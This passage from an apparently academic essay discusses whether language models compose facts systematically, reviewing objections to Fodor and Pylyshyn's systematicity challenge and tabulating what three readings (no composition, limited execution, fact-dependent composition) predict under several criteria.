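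There are several objections to using systematicity as a criterion. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes two common replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn: that neural networks can be more systematic than they claimed, and that people can be less so. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against expecting near-perfect accuracy from models while ignoring human mistakes. But that warning does not explain the near-total failure of Zhang and colleagues' model on isolated second facts.

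*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts a different objection from the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa. A Turing machine can have separate symbols for "John", "Mary" and "loves" and still be unable to handle some combinations of them. Gaps in a model's behaviour therefore don't prove that its representations lack reusable parts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge is to explain why systematicity should follow from a neural network's design, and researchers still disagree about whether neural networks have met it. *Whither symbols* considers the evidence for compositionality more positive in large language models than in earlier networks. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested a network that its developers had trained to combine rules, and it struggled with rules only slightly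 different from those in its training. Even if nothing in a language model's design guaranteed systematicity, that particular model could still learn to compose facts widely.

### Observations that would separate the readings

The table shows what each reading predicts under each criterion, for questions without shortcuts whose single facts the model knows.

| Criterion | No composition | Limited execution | Fact-dependent composition |
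|---|---|---|---|
| Success under ordinary conditions | Immediate answers are no better than guesses. | The model answers some questions about every kind of fact, but fewer when the bridge entity forms late. | The model answers most questions about some facts and almost none about others. |
| Success once an obstacle is removed | Filler tokens or a fixed patch help no more than a control. | One patch, chosen on other questions, repairs failures for every kind of fact. | Failures persist for certain facts until the model receives further training. |
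| Reliable success when the model tries | Swapping the bridge entity has no effect, so the answers are not attempts to compose. | The model attempts all kinds of questions, and more attempts succeed when it has more room to compute. | Attempts succeed reliably for some facts and fail for others under all conditions. |
| Systematicity | Success on one question does not predict success on others with the same structure. | Success extends to other questions with the same structure if the bridge entity forms equally early. | Success does not extend to some second facts, even when the bridge entity forms equally early. |

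The same model can meet some of these criteria and fail others. If limited execution explains its failures, the model has the competence to compose facts but may be unable to do so in a product that requires immediate answers. If composition depends on which fact is involved, the model may reliably answer questions about countries, which is a real but narrow ability, and still not be systematic.
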